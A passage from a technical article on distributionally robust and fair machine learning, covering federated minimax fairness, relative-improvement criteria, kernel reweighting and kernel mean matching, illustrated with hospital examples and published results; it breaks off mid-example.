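4. The server averages the models in proportion to the clients' numbers of records, and combines the reported losses into one figure per group.
5. The server adds to each μₐ a step size times group a's loss, then moves to the nearest weights that sum to one.

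The final model is the average over all rounds. Suppose groups A and B have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.1 and 0.4, and the step size is 1. The weights start at the groups' shares and rise to 1.0 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.25 from each makes them sum to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25. The weights per record are then 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83 and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so a record from group B counts three times as much as one from group A.

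Since each client takes only one step, averaging the models is equivalent to taking one step on the pooled, weighted records. Papadaki and colleagues prove that FedMinMax gives the same model as the corresponding algorithm on pooled data, even if some clients have no records from some groups. But every client has to take part in every round and reveal to the server how well the model does on each of its groups.

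They tested it with 40 clients on several datasets. On Adult, the census data from the previous section, they formed four groups by combining sex with income, and gave each client the same mix. These are the losses on test data:

| Group | Federated averaging | Client minimax | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men earning up to $50,000 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Men earning more | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.453 |
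| Women earning up to $50,000 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.415 |
| Women earning more | 1.121 | 1.096 | 0.347 |

As the theory predicts, client minimax barely improved on federated averaging when all clients had the same mix of groups. It did as well as FedMinMax when each client had records from only one group.

FedMinMax cut the highest group loss from 1.12 to 0.45. Women earning more than $50,000, who initially had the highest loss, account for only 1,179 of the 32,561 training records, and the loss for the 9,592 women earning less rose fivefold. If the target population has the same group proportions as the training data, the average loss rises from about 0.33 to 0.42.

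These groups are also unusual because they are defined partly by income, which is the outcome the model predicts. Federated averaging does badly on high-earning women largely because few women in the data earn that much, and reweighting can correct for this. Groups defined only by demographic traits seem to leave less room for improvement. In a test that predicted employment for nine racial categories, with the same racial mix at each client, the highest group loss fell only from 0.556 to 0.545. When the groups combined race with employment status, it fell from 0.486 to 0.383, though with a different type of model.

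### Separate weights for each group at each client

A developer may want to protect clients and groups together. *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives a separate weight to each subgroup, meaning each group at each client, such as minority patients at the rural hospital. The method is a federated version of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model against the worst mixture of known groups. As with the domains in the previous section, the highest loss over subgroups is an upper bound on the highest loss over clients.

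Their algorithm, G-DRFA, uses the random snapshots described in the previous section to update the weights after several local steps. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on Adult with groups formed from sex and income, and split the records evenly among four clients:

| | Worst group's accuracy | Worst client's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 20.3% | 82.1% |
| Client weights | 20.2% | 82.0% |
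| Weights for each group at each client | 68.6% | 74.9% |

The worst group gains 48 points, while the worst client loses 7. An adversary that can reweight individual records has an even larger uncertainty set, but the version tested reached only 21.6% on the worst group. The paper attributes this to excessive pessimism and sensitivity to outliers.

*Towards Multi-level Fairness and Robustness on Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, again predicting income but with the 50 US states as clients. With client weights, accuracy was 71.8% in the worst state but 40.8% for the worst group. Weighting each group in each state raised these to 72.1% and 74.3%. The paper describes the groups as genders, but they probably combine gender with income. If there were only two groups, the reported spread for federated averaging would imply accuracies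 of 41% and 80%, or about 60% overall, yet even the worst state had 70.7%.

Separate weights work less well for the worst group when clients are small. Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with a variant that has a weight for each group at each client, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs as groups. With 10 clients, the worst group's loss was 0.358 for the variant and 0.352 for FedMinMax. With 40 clients, and so fewer records per group at each client, it was 0.381 for the variant and 0.351 for FedMinMax. Shared weights are the better choice if a group is alike at every client. Otherwise, they can fail to protect members of the group at one client who fare much worse than the rest.

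### Parity and the levelling-down objection

Minimax fairness allows error rates to differ between groups. Suppose no model can get group B's error below 20%, while group A's can be as low as 10%. Minimax allows this gap, but a rule requiring equal error rates would force the developer to raise group A's error to 20%, which helps nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of argument against equality the levelling-down objection.

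Demographic parity has the same problem. The model in the first section gave follow-up places to 32 of every 100 patients in group 0 and 50 of every 100 in group 1. The hospitals could reach parity by withdrawing 18 places per 100 patients from group 1 without reassigning them. Papadaki and colleagues similarly argue that methods which enforce zero disparity degrade results for better-off groups, and that minimax suits healthcare and finance better because it harms a group only when necessary.

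A defender of parity can reply that places are usually scarce, and that a hospital with a fixed number of them will use them all. If the two groups are the same size, parity then gives each group 41 places per hundred patients, so nine more patients per hundred in group 0 get help. The objection is much stronger for a measure such as diagnostic accuracy, where making the model worse for one group frees up nothing for the other.

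Defenders of demographic parity can also argue that minimax fairness, like equalized odds, relies on recorded outcomes, while demographic parity does not. If many of group 0's return visits go unrecorded, a model that wrongly predicts few returns will have a low measured loss on that group, and the adversary will give the group no extra weight.

The philosopher Larry Temkin replied more generally that inequality can be bad in one respect even when removing it would benefit nobody. A person who believes this can still agree that levelling down is wrong overall. For a developer, this view suggests limiting or penalising gaps instead of forbidding them.

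Minimax can also level down, making one group worse off without helping another, because it depends only on the highest loss. If one model has errors of 10% and 20% on the two groups and another has 18% and 20%, plain minimax ranks them equally. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) rules out the second model by also requiring Pareto optimality, which means that no other model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Plain minimax guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other model is better for every group. To address this, the FedMinMax objective keeps every group's weight above a small positive number, so that every group's loss always affects training.

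This property, often called "no unnecessary harm", still permits substantial harm. A model could raise group A's error from 10% to 19% to lower group B's from 20% to 19.9% and still satisfy both conditions. Error rose in a similar way for low-earning women in the Adult test.

Many of these papers cite John Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Protecting the worst-off group in a model resembles this principle only in part. Rawls was concerned with how a society's main institutions distribute things like income over whole lives, and he gave equal liberties and fair opportunity priority over the difference principle. The group with the highest prediction error may not be disadvantaged. In the Adult experiment of Mohri and colleagues, that group was people with doctorates. Both papers by Zhang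 and colleagues cite the difference principle, yet they measure fairness by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which would improve if accuracy fell for the better-off groups alone.

### Loss, regret and relative improvement

A group can have the highest loss simply because its outcomes are hard to predict. The adversary then keeps adding weight to it, although no model could do much better. One remedy is to compare regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve for that group:

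regret(w) = rₐ(w) − rₐ(best model for group a)

In the one-parameter example, regret excludes the 10 that represents unavoidable variation in rural outcomes, so the minimax solution moves from w = 8 to w = 7, halfway between the hospitals' optima of 2 and 12.

Regret has its own difficulty, because a given reduction in loss may mean much more to one group than to another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, divide each group's gain over a simple baseline model by the most that it could have gained:

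RI(w) = [rₐ(baseline) − rₐ(w)] / [rₐ(baseline) − rₐ(best model for group a)]

A value of 100% means that the group does as well as it would with its own best model, and a negative value means that it would be better off with the baseline. Training maximises the lowest RI of any group. Suppose that both hospitals used w = 0 before the project began. The three yardsticks then lead to very different models:

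| What training compares | w | City loss | Rural loss | City RI | Rural RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 8 | 18.0 | 18.0 | −800% | 89% |
| Regret | 7 | 12.5 | 22.5 | −525% | 83% |
| Relative improvement | 3.43 | 1.0 | 46.7 | 49% | 49% |

The city hospital had little to gain, since its baseline loss was only 2. Choosing a model by either of the first two yardsticks leaves it far worse off than if it had stayed out of the project.

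Han and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They predicted the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone, with the average income as the baseline. Age can improve predictions for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. Minimax regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so white workers would have been better off with the baseline. Han and colleagues' own criterion gave both groups a relative improvement of 57%.

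Maximizing the worst-case RI can't leave any group worse off than the baseline, provided that the baseline is among the models training can choose. The baseline has an RI of zero for every group, so the model with the highest worst-case RI must score at least zero for every group. In game theory, this way of dividing gains is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a bargaining problem in which the players fall back on the baseline if they fail to agree.

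North Dakota is an extreme case, but unequal predictability is common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a state, a grouping (by sex or race) and a single predictor. In 27% of them, the two groups' potential gains were within about 25% of each other, and in 26%, one group's gain was more than twice the other's. Models with many predictors might show smaller differences.

Relative improvement depends heavily on the baseline. If the hospitals had started from w = 20 instead of 0, the solution would be about 8.9 instead of 3.4. Whoever was better off before the project keeps an advantage, which is hard to defend if the old arrangement was unfair. The criterion also does not account for the absolute size of gains and losses. Moving from the regret solution to w = 3.43 lowers the city hospital's loss by 11.5 units and raises the rural hospital's by 24.2. When a group has almost nothing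 to gain, the denominator is close to zero, so small sampling errors can change the ratio a lot. In the error bound of Han and colleagues, halving the smallest potential gain means training needs about four times as many records for the same precision.

They don't recommend their criterion for every purpose. Each criterion follows from a different set of principles, and they suggest that developers first decide which principles matter in their case.

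### Scarce places and poorly understood groups

Unequal predictability has a different effect when a model allocates a fixed number of places. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) measure a group's outcome by the share of its members who both need a place and get one. Max-min fairness maximizes the lowest of these shares.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, 100 patients in each group will come back, and there are 100 places to give out. In group 1, good medical histories identify 100 patients, 90 of whom will come back. In group 2, the records don't help predict who will come back, so each place has a 10% chance of going to someone who needs it.

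| Rule | Places for group 1 | Places for group 2 | Places that reach patients who come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many as possible | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Max-min fairness | 10 | 90 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 |

Max-min fairness gives nine tenths of the places to the group where they do less good. Equal true positive rates would require the same split, because both groups have the same number of returning patients. Demographic parity would instead give each group 50 places.

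Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, in such settings, the ratio of the number of people in need reached by the best allocation to the number reached under max-min fairness has no upper limit. Under proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the groups' shares instead of the lowest share, this ratio is bounded. Neither rule addresses the underlying problem that the hospitals know too little about group 2. Better records for that group would let the same 90 places help many more people.

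### Groups without labels

All these methods require a group label for each person. Hospitals often don't record religion or sexual orientation, privacy rules may forbid collecting them, and people may object to a model on behalf of a group nobody considered during training.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Fairness without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), for systems that retrain on their own users' data. People who get poor results from such a system leave, so the next model has fewer records like theirs and serves them even worse. Their method trains on the records whose losses exceed a threshold, whoever those records belong to.

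In 2024, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, brought the idea to federated learning. The developer chooses only a minimum group size, α, as a share of the population. Training then minimises

(1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × mean loss

where CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of losses, as in the previous section, and ε is usually small. FedeRage minimises a similar blend, but over the losses of small batches. Here each record counts separately, and the aim is to protect people instead of clients that rarely take part.

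The guarantee holds because a group that makes up a fraction α of the population cannot have a higher average loss than the fraction α of records with the highest losses, and the limit is lower for larger groups. The CVaR is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every group of at least that size, including groups defined only after the model is in use. The second term, the mean loss, prevents training from neglecting everyone else.

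Clients can find the worst records without pooling them by adjusting a loss threshold along with the model, as in FedeRage, while the server averages both. All clients share one threshold, which matters when the people the model serves badly are concentrated in one place. Suppose a city hospital and a rural hospital have ten records each, and α is 10%. The two highest losses are 3 and 2 at the city hospital and 10 and 9 at the rural one. With a shared threshold, the worst two records are both rural, and their average loss is 9.5. Taking the worst tenth of each hospital's records instead gives one record from each, with an average loss of 6.5, which understates how badly a group could fare.

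Some methods give each client a separate adversary. In *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues, 2026), this adversary reweights the client's records, and the client never shares the weights with the server. This protects badly served people within every client, but the server then averages over clients, so a client where everyone is badly served gets no extra weight.

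A small α protects small groups, but it can make the model useless. Suppose that 10% of patients come back and that the recorded features reveal nothing about which ones. The calibrated prediction is 10% for everyone, which gives the patients who do come back a loss of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. With α = 10%, these patients are exactly the "group" that training tries to protect. Predicting 50% for everyone cuts the worst loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69 but gives no information about any patient. In this example (taking ε as zero), the best prediction under the training objective is 50% for any α of 20% or less, and 20% for α = 50%.

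Papadaki and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments that included intensive-care records from 11 hospitals. Their method did about as well on the worst-off records as methods that pool all the data. But at the smallest values of α, a classifier that gave every outcome the same probability did better on those records than the trained models. Minorities of a few per cent may therefore benefit little from this approach unless the features predict the outcome well.

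## Kernel weights on individual records

A single weight for each client can't represent every target population. If both hospitals have the same mix of ages, no choice of λ will reproduce the age mix of the coastal town full of retirees. The CVaR methods at the end of the previous section instead weight each record by its loss alone, so two patients with nearly identical features can get very different weights. As a compromise, kernel weights give each record its own weight but require similar records to have similar weights.

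Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) developed kernel weights for data held in one place in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. Wen had already described the idea in a 2013 master's thesis with the same title. Their motivating example was medical predictors, which clinicians may use on local patients quite unlike those in the training data. Du and colleagues brought kernel weights into federated learning with AgnosticFair, which also uses them in a fairness constraint.

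### Mixing neighbourhoods

The weight of a record with features x is

θ(x) = Σₘ αₘ Kₘ(x), with 0 ≤ αₘ ≤ B

where the average of θ over the training records must be 1. Each Kₘ is usually a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − bₘ‖² / 2σ²), around a fixed point bₘ, the centre. The developer chooses the centres, the width σ and the cap B. The adversary then chooses the coefficients αₘ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible.

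Each centre defines a neighbourhood, which is the training population with every record weighted by its similarity to that centre. If sₘ is the average similarity of the training records to centre m, neighbourhood m contributes a share αₘsₘ of the target population. These shares sum to one because θ averages 1. The adversary therefore mixes neighbourhoods much as it mixed clients in agnostic federated learning, except that neighbourhoods can overlap and draw records from several clients.

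For a fixed model, the adversary's best strategy is to give the neighbourhood with the highest average loss the largest share the cap allows, B × sₘ, then do the same for the neighbourhood with the next highest loss, and so on until the shares cover the whole population. A server can compute this from two sums per centre from each client: the sum of the similarities between the client's records and the centre, and the sum of each similarity multiplied by that record's loss.

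However, each client needs the kernel centres to calculate its weights. Du and colleagues took theirs from the training data. If those centres are actual records, sharing them with every client defeats part of the purpose of federated learning. Invented records or averages of many records would be safer.

### The centres decide who is protected

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of people aged 25, 45 and 65, and the developer places Gaussian kernels at 25 and 65 with σ = 10. A person 20 years from a centre has a similarity of exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 to it, and a person 40 years away has a similarity of exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003. The two neighbourhoods are therefore:

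| | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood of 25 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| Neighbourhood of 65 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% |

The adversary can raise 65-year-olds to about 88% of the population by using only the second neighbourhood. But 45-year-olds make up about 12% of both neighbourhoods, so their share stays at about 12% whatever the adversary does, below their one-third share of the training data.

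This can make training against the adversary worse than ordinary training. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.10 on people aged 25 and 65 and 0.60 on people aged 45, while model Q has a loss of 0.25 on everyone. P averages 0.27 on the training population, so ordinary training picks Q. Against the adversary, P's loss is 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.60 ≈ 0.16, so adversarial training picks P. But P does worse than Q on the original population and much worse in a town of 45-year-olds.

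Adding a third centre at 45 fixes this. The adversary can then vary the share of 45-year-olds between 12% and 79%, which raises P's worst loss to about 0.49, so the learner picks Q. A missing centre is easy for a developer to spot when the data contains only three ages, but much harder when there are forty features.

### The width and the cap

The width determines how sharply the adversary can separate one kind of person from another. With centres at 25 and 65 only, the example changes as follows:

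| σ | Highest share of 65-year-olds | Share of 45-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 57% | 35% |

Wen and colleagues and Du and colleagues both describe a smaller σ as giving the adversary more possible populations, which is true only near the centres. A smaller σ also shrinks the weights of people far from every centre, and at σ = 5 the 45-year-olds have almost no effect on training. A very large σ makes everyone about equally similar to every centre, so all weights approach 1 and the adversary has no power.

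The cap B limits how much of the population one neighbourhood can supply. In the example with σ = 10, a cap of 1.5 would limit the 65-year-olds to 50%, while any cap above about 2.6 would have no effect. B caps the coefficients, not the weights, so if ten centres lie close together, a record near all of them can have a weight of almost 10B, provided the average weight over all records is still 1.

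Both papers set B to 5 and report that the coefficients rarely reach it. Wen and colleagues put a centre on every training record and set σ to the average distance from a record to its n/5-th nearest neighbour, where n is the number of records. Du and colleagues used 200 centres and σ = 1, with features scaled to between 0 and 1 and each category coded as a separate zero or one. Two people who differ only in occupation are then √2 apart and have a similarity of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If they differ in four categorical attributes, their similarity is about 0.02.

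If the cap and the average of 1 are the only limits, the neighbourhood with the highest loss always reaches the cap unless its average similarity sₘ is at least 1/B, or 0.2. The cap therefore matters rarely only if the neighbourhoods are too broad to isolate a small group. If the developer narrows them to single out such a group, the cap starts to bind.

### Are client weights a special case?

Du and colleagues present agnostic federated learning as a special case of their framework. They say the Gaussian kernel Kₘ can be replaced with an indicator function that equals 1 for one client's records and 0 for all others, so that each client is its own neighbourhood.

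The weights follow from the definition of a mixture. Client k's average loss counts λₖ, and each of its nₖ records makes up 1/nₖ of that average. The weighted loss over all n records is thus

Σₖ λₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ lossᵢₖ = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (λₖ · n/nₖ) lossᵢₖ

and the weight of each record at client k is λₖ · n/nₖ. Equation 3.9 in the paper by Du and colleagues gives λₖ · nₖ/n instead, which appears to have the ratio upside down. The difference is easy to see if the city hospital, with 9,000 records, and the rural hospital, with 1,000, are each to make up half of the target:

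| Weight per record | City | Rural | Average over all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| λₖ · n/nₖ | 0.56 | 5 | 1 |
| λₖ · nₖ/n | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The second formula breaks the rule that weights average 1. Even after rescaling, it would shrink the rural hospital to 1.2% of the population instead of raising it to 50%. This is probably a notation error, and the Gaussian version of the method doesn't depend on it.

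Even with the ratio corrected, the claim needs qualifying. A cap of B on λₖ · n/nₖ keeps λₖ from exceeding B times the client's share of the records. In the Adult experiment of Mohri and colleagues, people with doctorates were 1.3% of the training data, and the adversary could raise their weight to 100%. With B = 5, it could raise their weight only to about 6%. Reproducing the original experiment would take a cap of at least 79. For the two hospitals, B = 5 limits the rural weight to 50%, and the one-parameter model would settle at w = 7 instead of the w = 8 it reached under agnostic training.

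The more serious difficulty is that θ(x) depends only on the features. Du and colleagues assume that all clients share one relation p(y | x) between features and outcome, so only the mix of people can change. Mohri and colleagues instead mix the clients' joint distributions of features and outcomes, which allows p(y | x) to differ between clients.

In their example of a gap that more data can't close, all patients have identical features, so a function of x has to give every record the same weight. Since weights average 1, that weight is 1. The adversary can't change it, and training returns the pooled model, whose worst loss is 0.84, compared with 0.69 under client weights. Kernel weights could match 0.69 only if x included the client's identity. Assuming a shared relation between features and outcome would then no longer be harmless, because the model itself does not see that identity.

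Each kind of weighting can represent target populations that the other can't. If both hospitals have the same mix of ages, kernel weights can still represent the town full of retirees, but client weights can't. Client weights can account for differences between hospitals that the records leave out. A developer who expects both kinds of difference could give each client its own set of kernels, although this would leave fewer records for each coefficient.

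### Reweighting matters when the model is wrong

Suppose the true rates of return are 10% at age 25, 20% at 45 and 60% at 65. Given enough data, a model with a separate rate for each age learns these rates from any mix of ages. A model that uses one rate for everyone learns 30% from the training population, but about 55% when 65-year-olds make up 88% of the mix. Weighting the records changes only the second model, because a single rate can't be right for all three ages.

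Wen and colleagues prove a general version. They call a model a dominant strategy if no other model in its class has a lower expected loss under any weighting the adversary can choose. A model that is optimal at every x is always dominant. If any dominant strategy exists and equal weights lie in the interior of the adversary's set, the model from ordinary unweighted training is also dominant, so reweighting cannot produce a model in the class with lower expected loss under any of those weightings. The result concerns expected losses, and in a finite sample uneven weights also add noise.

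The theorem applies only if some choice of coefficients gives everyone a weight of 1. No choice does so in the age example with centres at 25 and 65, so the adversary could push the learner towards a worse model.

The result also gives the developer a test, which is to train one model normally and another against the adversary, then compare their worst losses over the adversary's set. If the losses differ, no dominant strategy exists and reweighting could help for some targets. If they match, that suggests ordinary training is good enough but doesn't prove it.

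In a simulation, Wen and colleagues fitted straight lines to 500 points. The two worst losses were almost the same at every σ when the true relation was a line, but a clear gap appeared even at moderate widths when it was a cubic curve. With linear models on ten real datasets, they found significant gaps on only two, one on liver disorders and one on car fuel consumption. Neither gap was significant with a more flexible model. Reweighting toward a known target reduced the test loss on those two datasets. Elsewhere it made no significant difference, including on data from 1,523 cancer patients, and in some cases it did harm because of noise.

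These findings depend on the strength of the adversary, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The number of datasets that need correcting goes from none to all as the adversary gets stronger, because no model of real data is exactly right. They chose a medium strength because it distinguished between the datasets. They advise considering a better model before using weights, which seems sensible for a hospital using logistic regression. A better model would not settle questions of demographic parity, however, because even a perfectly accurate model can have different risk differences in different populations.

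### Weights that are too free

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, letting the adversary weight every record as it likes, up to an overall limit, can achieve nothing. They limited the weights to a given divergence from equal weights and measured a classifier by its error rate.

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. The adversary moves as much weight as it can from correct predictions to mistakes, and the resulting worst-case error rate depends only on how many mistakes there are. A classifier with fewer errors on the training population therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, at least until that rate reaches 100%.

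The two models from the previous section illustrate this. Group A makes up 90% of the records and group B 10%. Model 1 has error rates of 10% and 40% on the two groups, and model 2 has 15% and 20%. Suppose no record may count more than three times.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training population | 13% | 15.5% |
| Worst error, free weights on records | 39% | 46.5% |
| Worst error, one weight per group | 19% | 16.5% |

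When the adversary can weight each person separately, it triples both models' error rates, so the learner picks model 1, as in ordinary training. If everyone in a group must have the same weight, the adversary can raise group B to 30% of the population but can't single out the people the model gets wrong, and the learner picks model 2.

In practice, training replaces the error rate with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, but Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't fix the method. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, training against the free adversary still leads to the best classifier for the training population. With limited data and a restricted model that outputs a single score, any solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. Regression is different because developers usually judge the model by the same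 loss they used to train it. Free weights can then make the model more robust, although outliers remain a danger.

Hu and colleagues recommend giving the same weight to all records in a group that the developer expects to grow or shrink as a whole. They tested this on linear models, with one weight per outcome class. In their results, the "worst mix" is the least favourable mix of classes within a set divergence from the original mix.

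| Error rate | Ordinary training | Free weights on records | One weight per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | |
| Original mix | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| Worst mix | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| **Letter** | | | |
| Original mix | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Worst mix | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| **Satimage** | | | |
| Original mix | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| Worst mix | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

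The comparison favours class weights because they are designed for this kind of change. Even so, they did not help on Satimage, where free weights did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Kernel weights could not have reproduced the class weights, because θ(x) does not depend on the outcome.

The argument also applies to kernel weights when σ is tiny and there is a centre on every record. Each record is then similar only to itself, θ(xᵢ) equals αᵢ, and the adversary can again weight each record freely up to the cap. A wider kernel prevents this because raising one record's weight also raises its neighbours' weights. Du and colleagues see an advantage in letting the adversary put weight on difficult records at any client. By the reasoning of Hu and colleagues, this helps only to the extent that difficult records have difficult neighbours. The same criticism applies to the CVaR methods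 for groups without labels if the goal is to reduce error rates.

### Kernel mean matching

When the developer has some records from the target, even without outcomes, there is no need for an adversary. Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in the 2000s, gives each training record a weight βᵢ so that the weighted training data resemble the target sample. It chooses the weights to minimise

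‖ (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ Φ(zⱼ) ‖, with 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B

where the zⱼ are the m target records. Φ(x) stands for the function that gives the similarity of x to any other point. The average of Φ over a population, its kernel mean, therefore shows how similar that population is on average to each point. With a Gaussian kernel, two different populations never have the same kernel mean.

The ideal weights are again the density ratios q(x)/p(x). Kernel mean matching approximates them without estimating either population's density, a hard task when there are many features. Training against an adversary that chooses kernel weights needs no target sample, but it optimizes the model for the worst population in a set rather than the one where the model will be used. Wen and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the adversary may choose only weights that make certain averages in the training data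 match those in the target sample.

*Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) studies how accurately the method estimates the average outcome in the target. The analysis requires the same p(y | x) in both populations and a density ratio of at most B. If the expected outcome is a smooth enough function for the chosen kernel, the error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample sizes. If the kernel suits the function badly, the error may shrink only with a power of the logarithm of the sample sizes, so slowly that extra data hardly help.

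Kernel mean matching's advantage over simpler methods is less certain in theory than in practice. One simpler method, the direct method, fits a model of the outcomes on the training data and averages its predictions over the target sample. Yu and Szepesvári concluded that kernel mean matching is superior to it. However, Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, found that in the simple case where the function suits the kernel, the standard bounds for kernel mean matching are no better than those for the direct method. Under both sets of bounds, the number of training records needed grows with B², where B is the upper limit on the density ratio, so a limit of 10 requires 25 times as many records as a limit of 2.

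Like other weighting methods, kernel mean matching is unreliable where the two populations barely overlap. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) therefore lets the method leave out some target records, so that it makes predictions only where the training data are informative. The paper uses this method to calibrate prediction sets, which list enough possible answers to include the true one with a chosen probability. In tests on molecules, it reduced the gap between the chosen and actual probability by more than half compared with existing approaches. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to tell a clinician that the model has no basis for a prediction for some patients, who would still need care.

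### Uncertainty sets defined by kernel distance

Kernels can also define the uncertainty set directly. The distance between two populations' kernel means is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which some methods also use as a fairness penalty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) lets the adversary pick any population within an MMD of ε from the training data. That population can include people who are not in the data, whereas θ(x) can only reweight existing records.

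These are the distances from the population with equal numbers aged 25, 45 and 65, again with σ = 10:

| Target population | Distance |
|---|---|
| Nine tenths as in training, one tenth aged 90 | 0.12 |
| Everyone aged 45 | 0.74 |
| Everyone aged 65 | 0.80 |
| Everyone aged 90 | 1.17 |
| Highest possible distance | 1.18 |

A set with ε = 0.75 contains the town of 45-year-olds, which the two badly placed centres did not cover. A Gaussian kernel gives almost no similarity to anyone far from the data, so it places all distant populations at about the same distance. A set large enough to include the town of 90-year-olds therefore includes almost every population.

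Searching through all these populations is impractical, but Staib and Jegelka show that the worst loss is at most

average training loss + ε × ‖loss‖

where the norm ‖loss‖ is large if the loss changes sharply as the features change. Training against the adversary thus roughly amounts to penalising uneven losses. With 10,000 records, a radius of about 0.045 is enough to include the population that the records came from, with 95% probability. To protect against a different population, the developer has to choose a larger ε by judgment. The bound for 90-year-olds also relies on the loss being as smooth at 90 as the norm implies, and there are no records with which to check this.

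*Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to many other uncertainty sets and losses. It replaces the search over populations with a search for a smooth function that lies above the loss everywhere and whose value over the uncertainty set is easier to bound.

The choice of kernel also matters a great deal. A linear kernel compares only averages, so a town where everyone is 45 would be at distance zero from the training population, whose average age is 45. Any set that contains one of them also contains every other population with that average. A kernel that distinguishes too few populations therefore makes training more cautious, because the adversary has more populations to choose from. Zhu and colleagues point out that with a Gaussian kernel, a radius of 2 admits every population, and the method then minimises the highest loss at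 any point. A radius of √2 is in fact enough, because Gaussian similarities are never negative.

With several clients, the differences between them can suggest how large the set should be. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, treat each data source and the unseen target as random draws from a wider collection of populations. They represent each source by its kernel mean, fit a ball around these points, and choose the decision that performs best under the worst population in the ball. In one example, a coffee shop must stock a new product before it has any sales, so it uses sales from four other shops. Mixtures of clients offer no comparable way to adjust how cautious the decision is, which they argue can make the decision too conservative.

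They guarantee that the ball contains a newly drawn population with high probability. This would suit a new hospital that resembles the existing ones about as much as they resemble each other. It does not cover a town that wants the model because no hospital like these has ever served it, since that town's population is not drawn from the same distribution.

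## AgnosticFair: the same weights in the loss and the fairness constraint

Kernel weights on the loss can make a model more accurate on an unfamiliar population, but they don't stop it from treating groups unequally there. Du and colleagues therefore use the same weights in both the loss and a fairness constraint. Their method, AgnosticFair, published at the SDM data-mining conference in 2021, is designed for high accuracy and a small risk difference on whichever population the adversary picks.

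The weighted risk difference counts each record θ(x) times:

RD(θ) = | Σ θ(x)[A = 1, Ŷ = 1] / Σ θ(x)[A = 1] − Σ θ(x)[A = 0, Ŷ = 1] / Σ θ(x)[A = 0] |

A square bracket equals 1 for records that meet its condition and 0 for the rest. With the correct weights for a target, this is the risk difference on that target, as Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, point out. Consider again the model that gives follow-up places to 20% of patients under 65 and 60% of older ones, and suppose group 1 has more older patients than group 0:

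| | Training data | Older patients weighted six times as heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 aged 65 or over | 20% | 60% |
| Share of group 0 aged 65 or over | 4% | 20% |
| Group 1's rate of places | 28% | 44% |
| Group 0's rate of places | 21.6% | 28% |
| Risk difference | 0.064 | 0.16 |

A limit of 0.1 on the training data would let this model through, although it exceeds the limit in an older town.

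### Distance from the decision boundary

The risk difference is awkward to train on. It depends only on which side of the decision boundary each patient falls, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed a smoother substitute. It uses the signed distance d(x) from the boundary, which is positive for patients who get a place and negative for the others. For logistic regression they use the score w·x, the model's log-odds of a positive outcome. The substitute is the covariance between group membership and this distance:

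C = (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā) d(xᵢ)

Here Ā, the average of A, is group 1's share of the records. C equals Ā(1 − Ā) times the gap between the two groups' average distances. The constraint requires C to lie between −τ and τ for some small threshold τ. Since C is linear in the parameters of such a model, adding the constraint keeps a convex training problem convex.

Equal average distances don't imply equal rates, however. Suppose each group has four patients:

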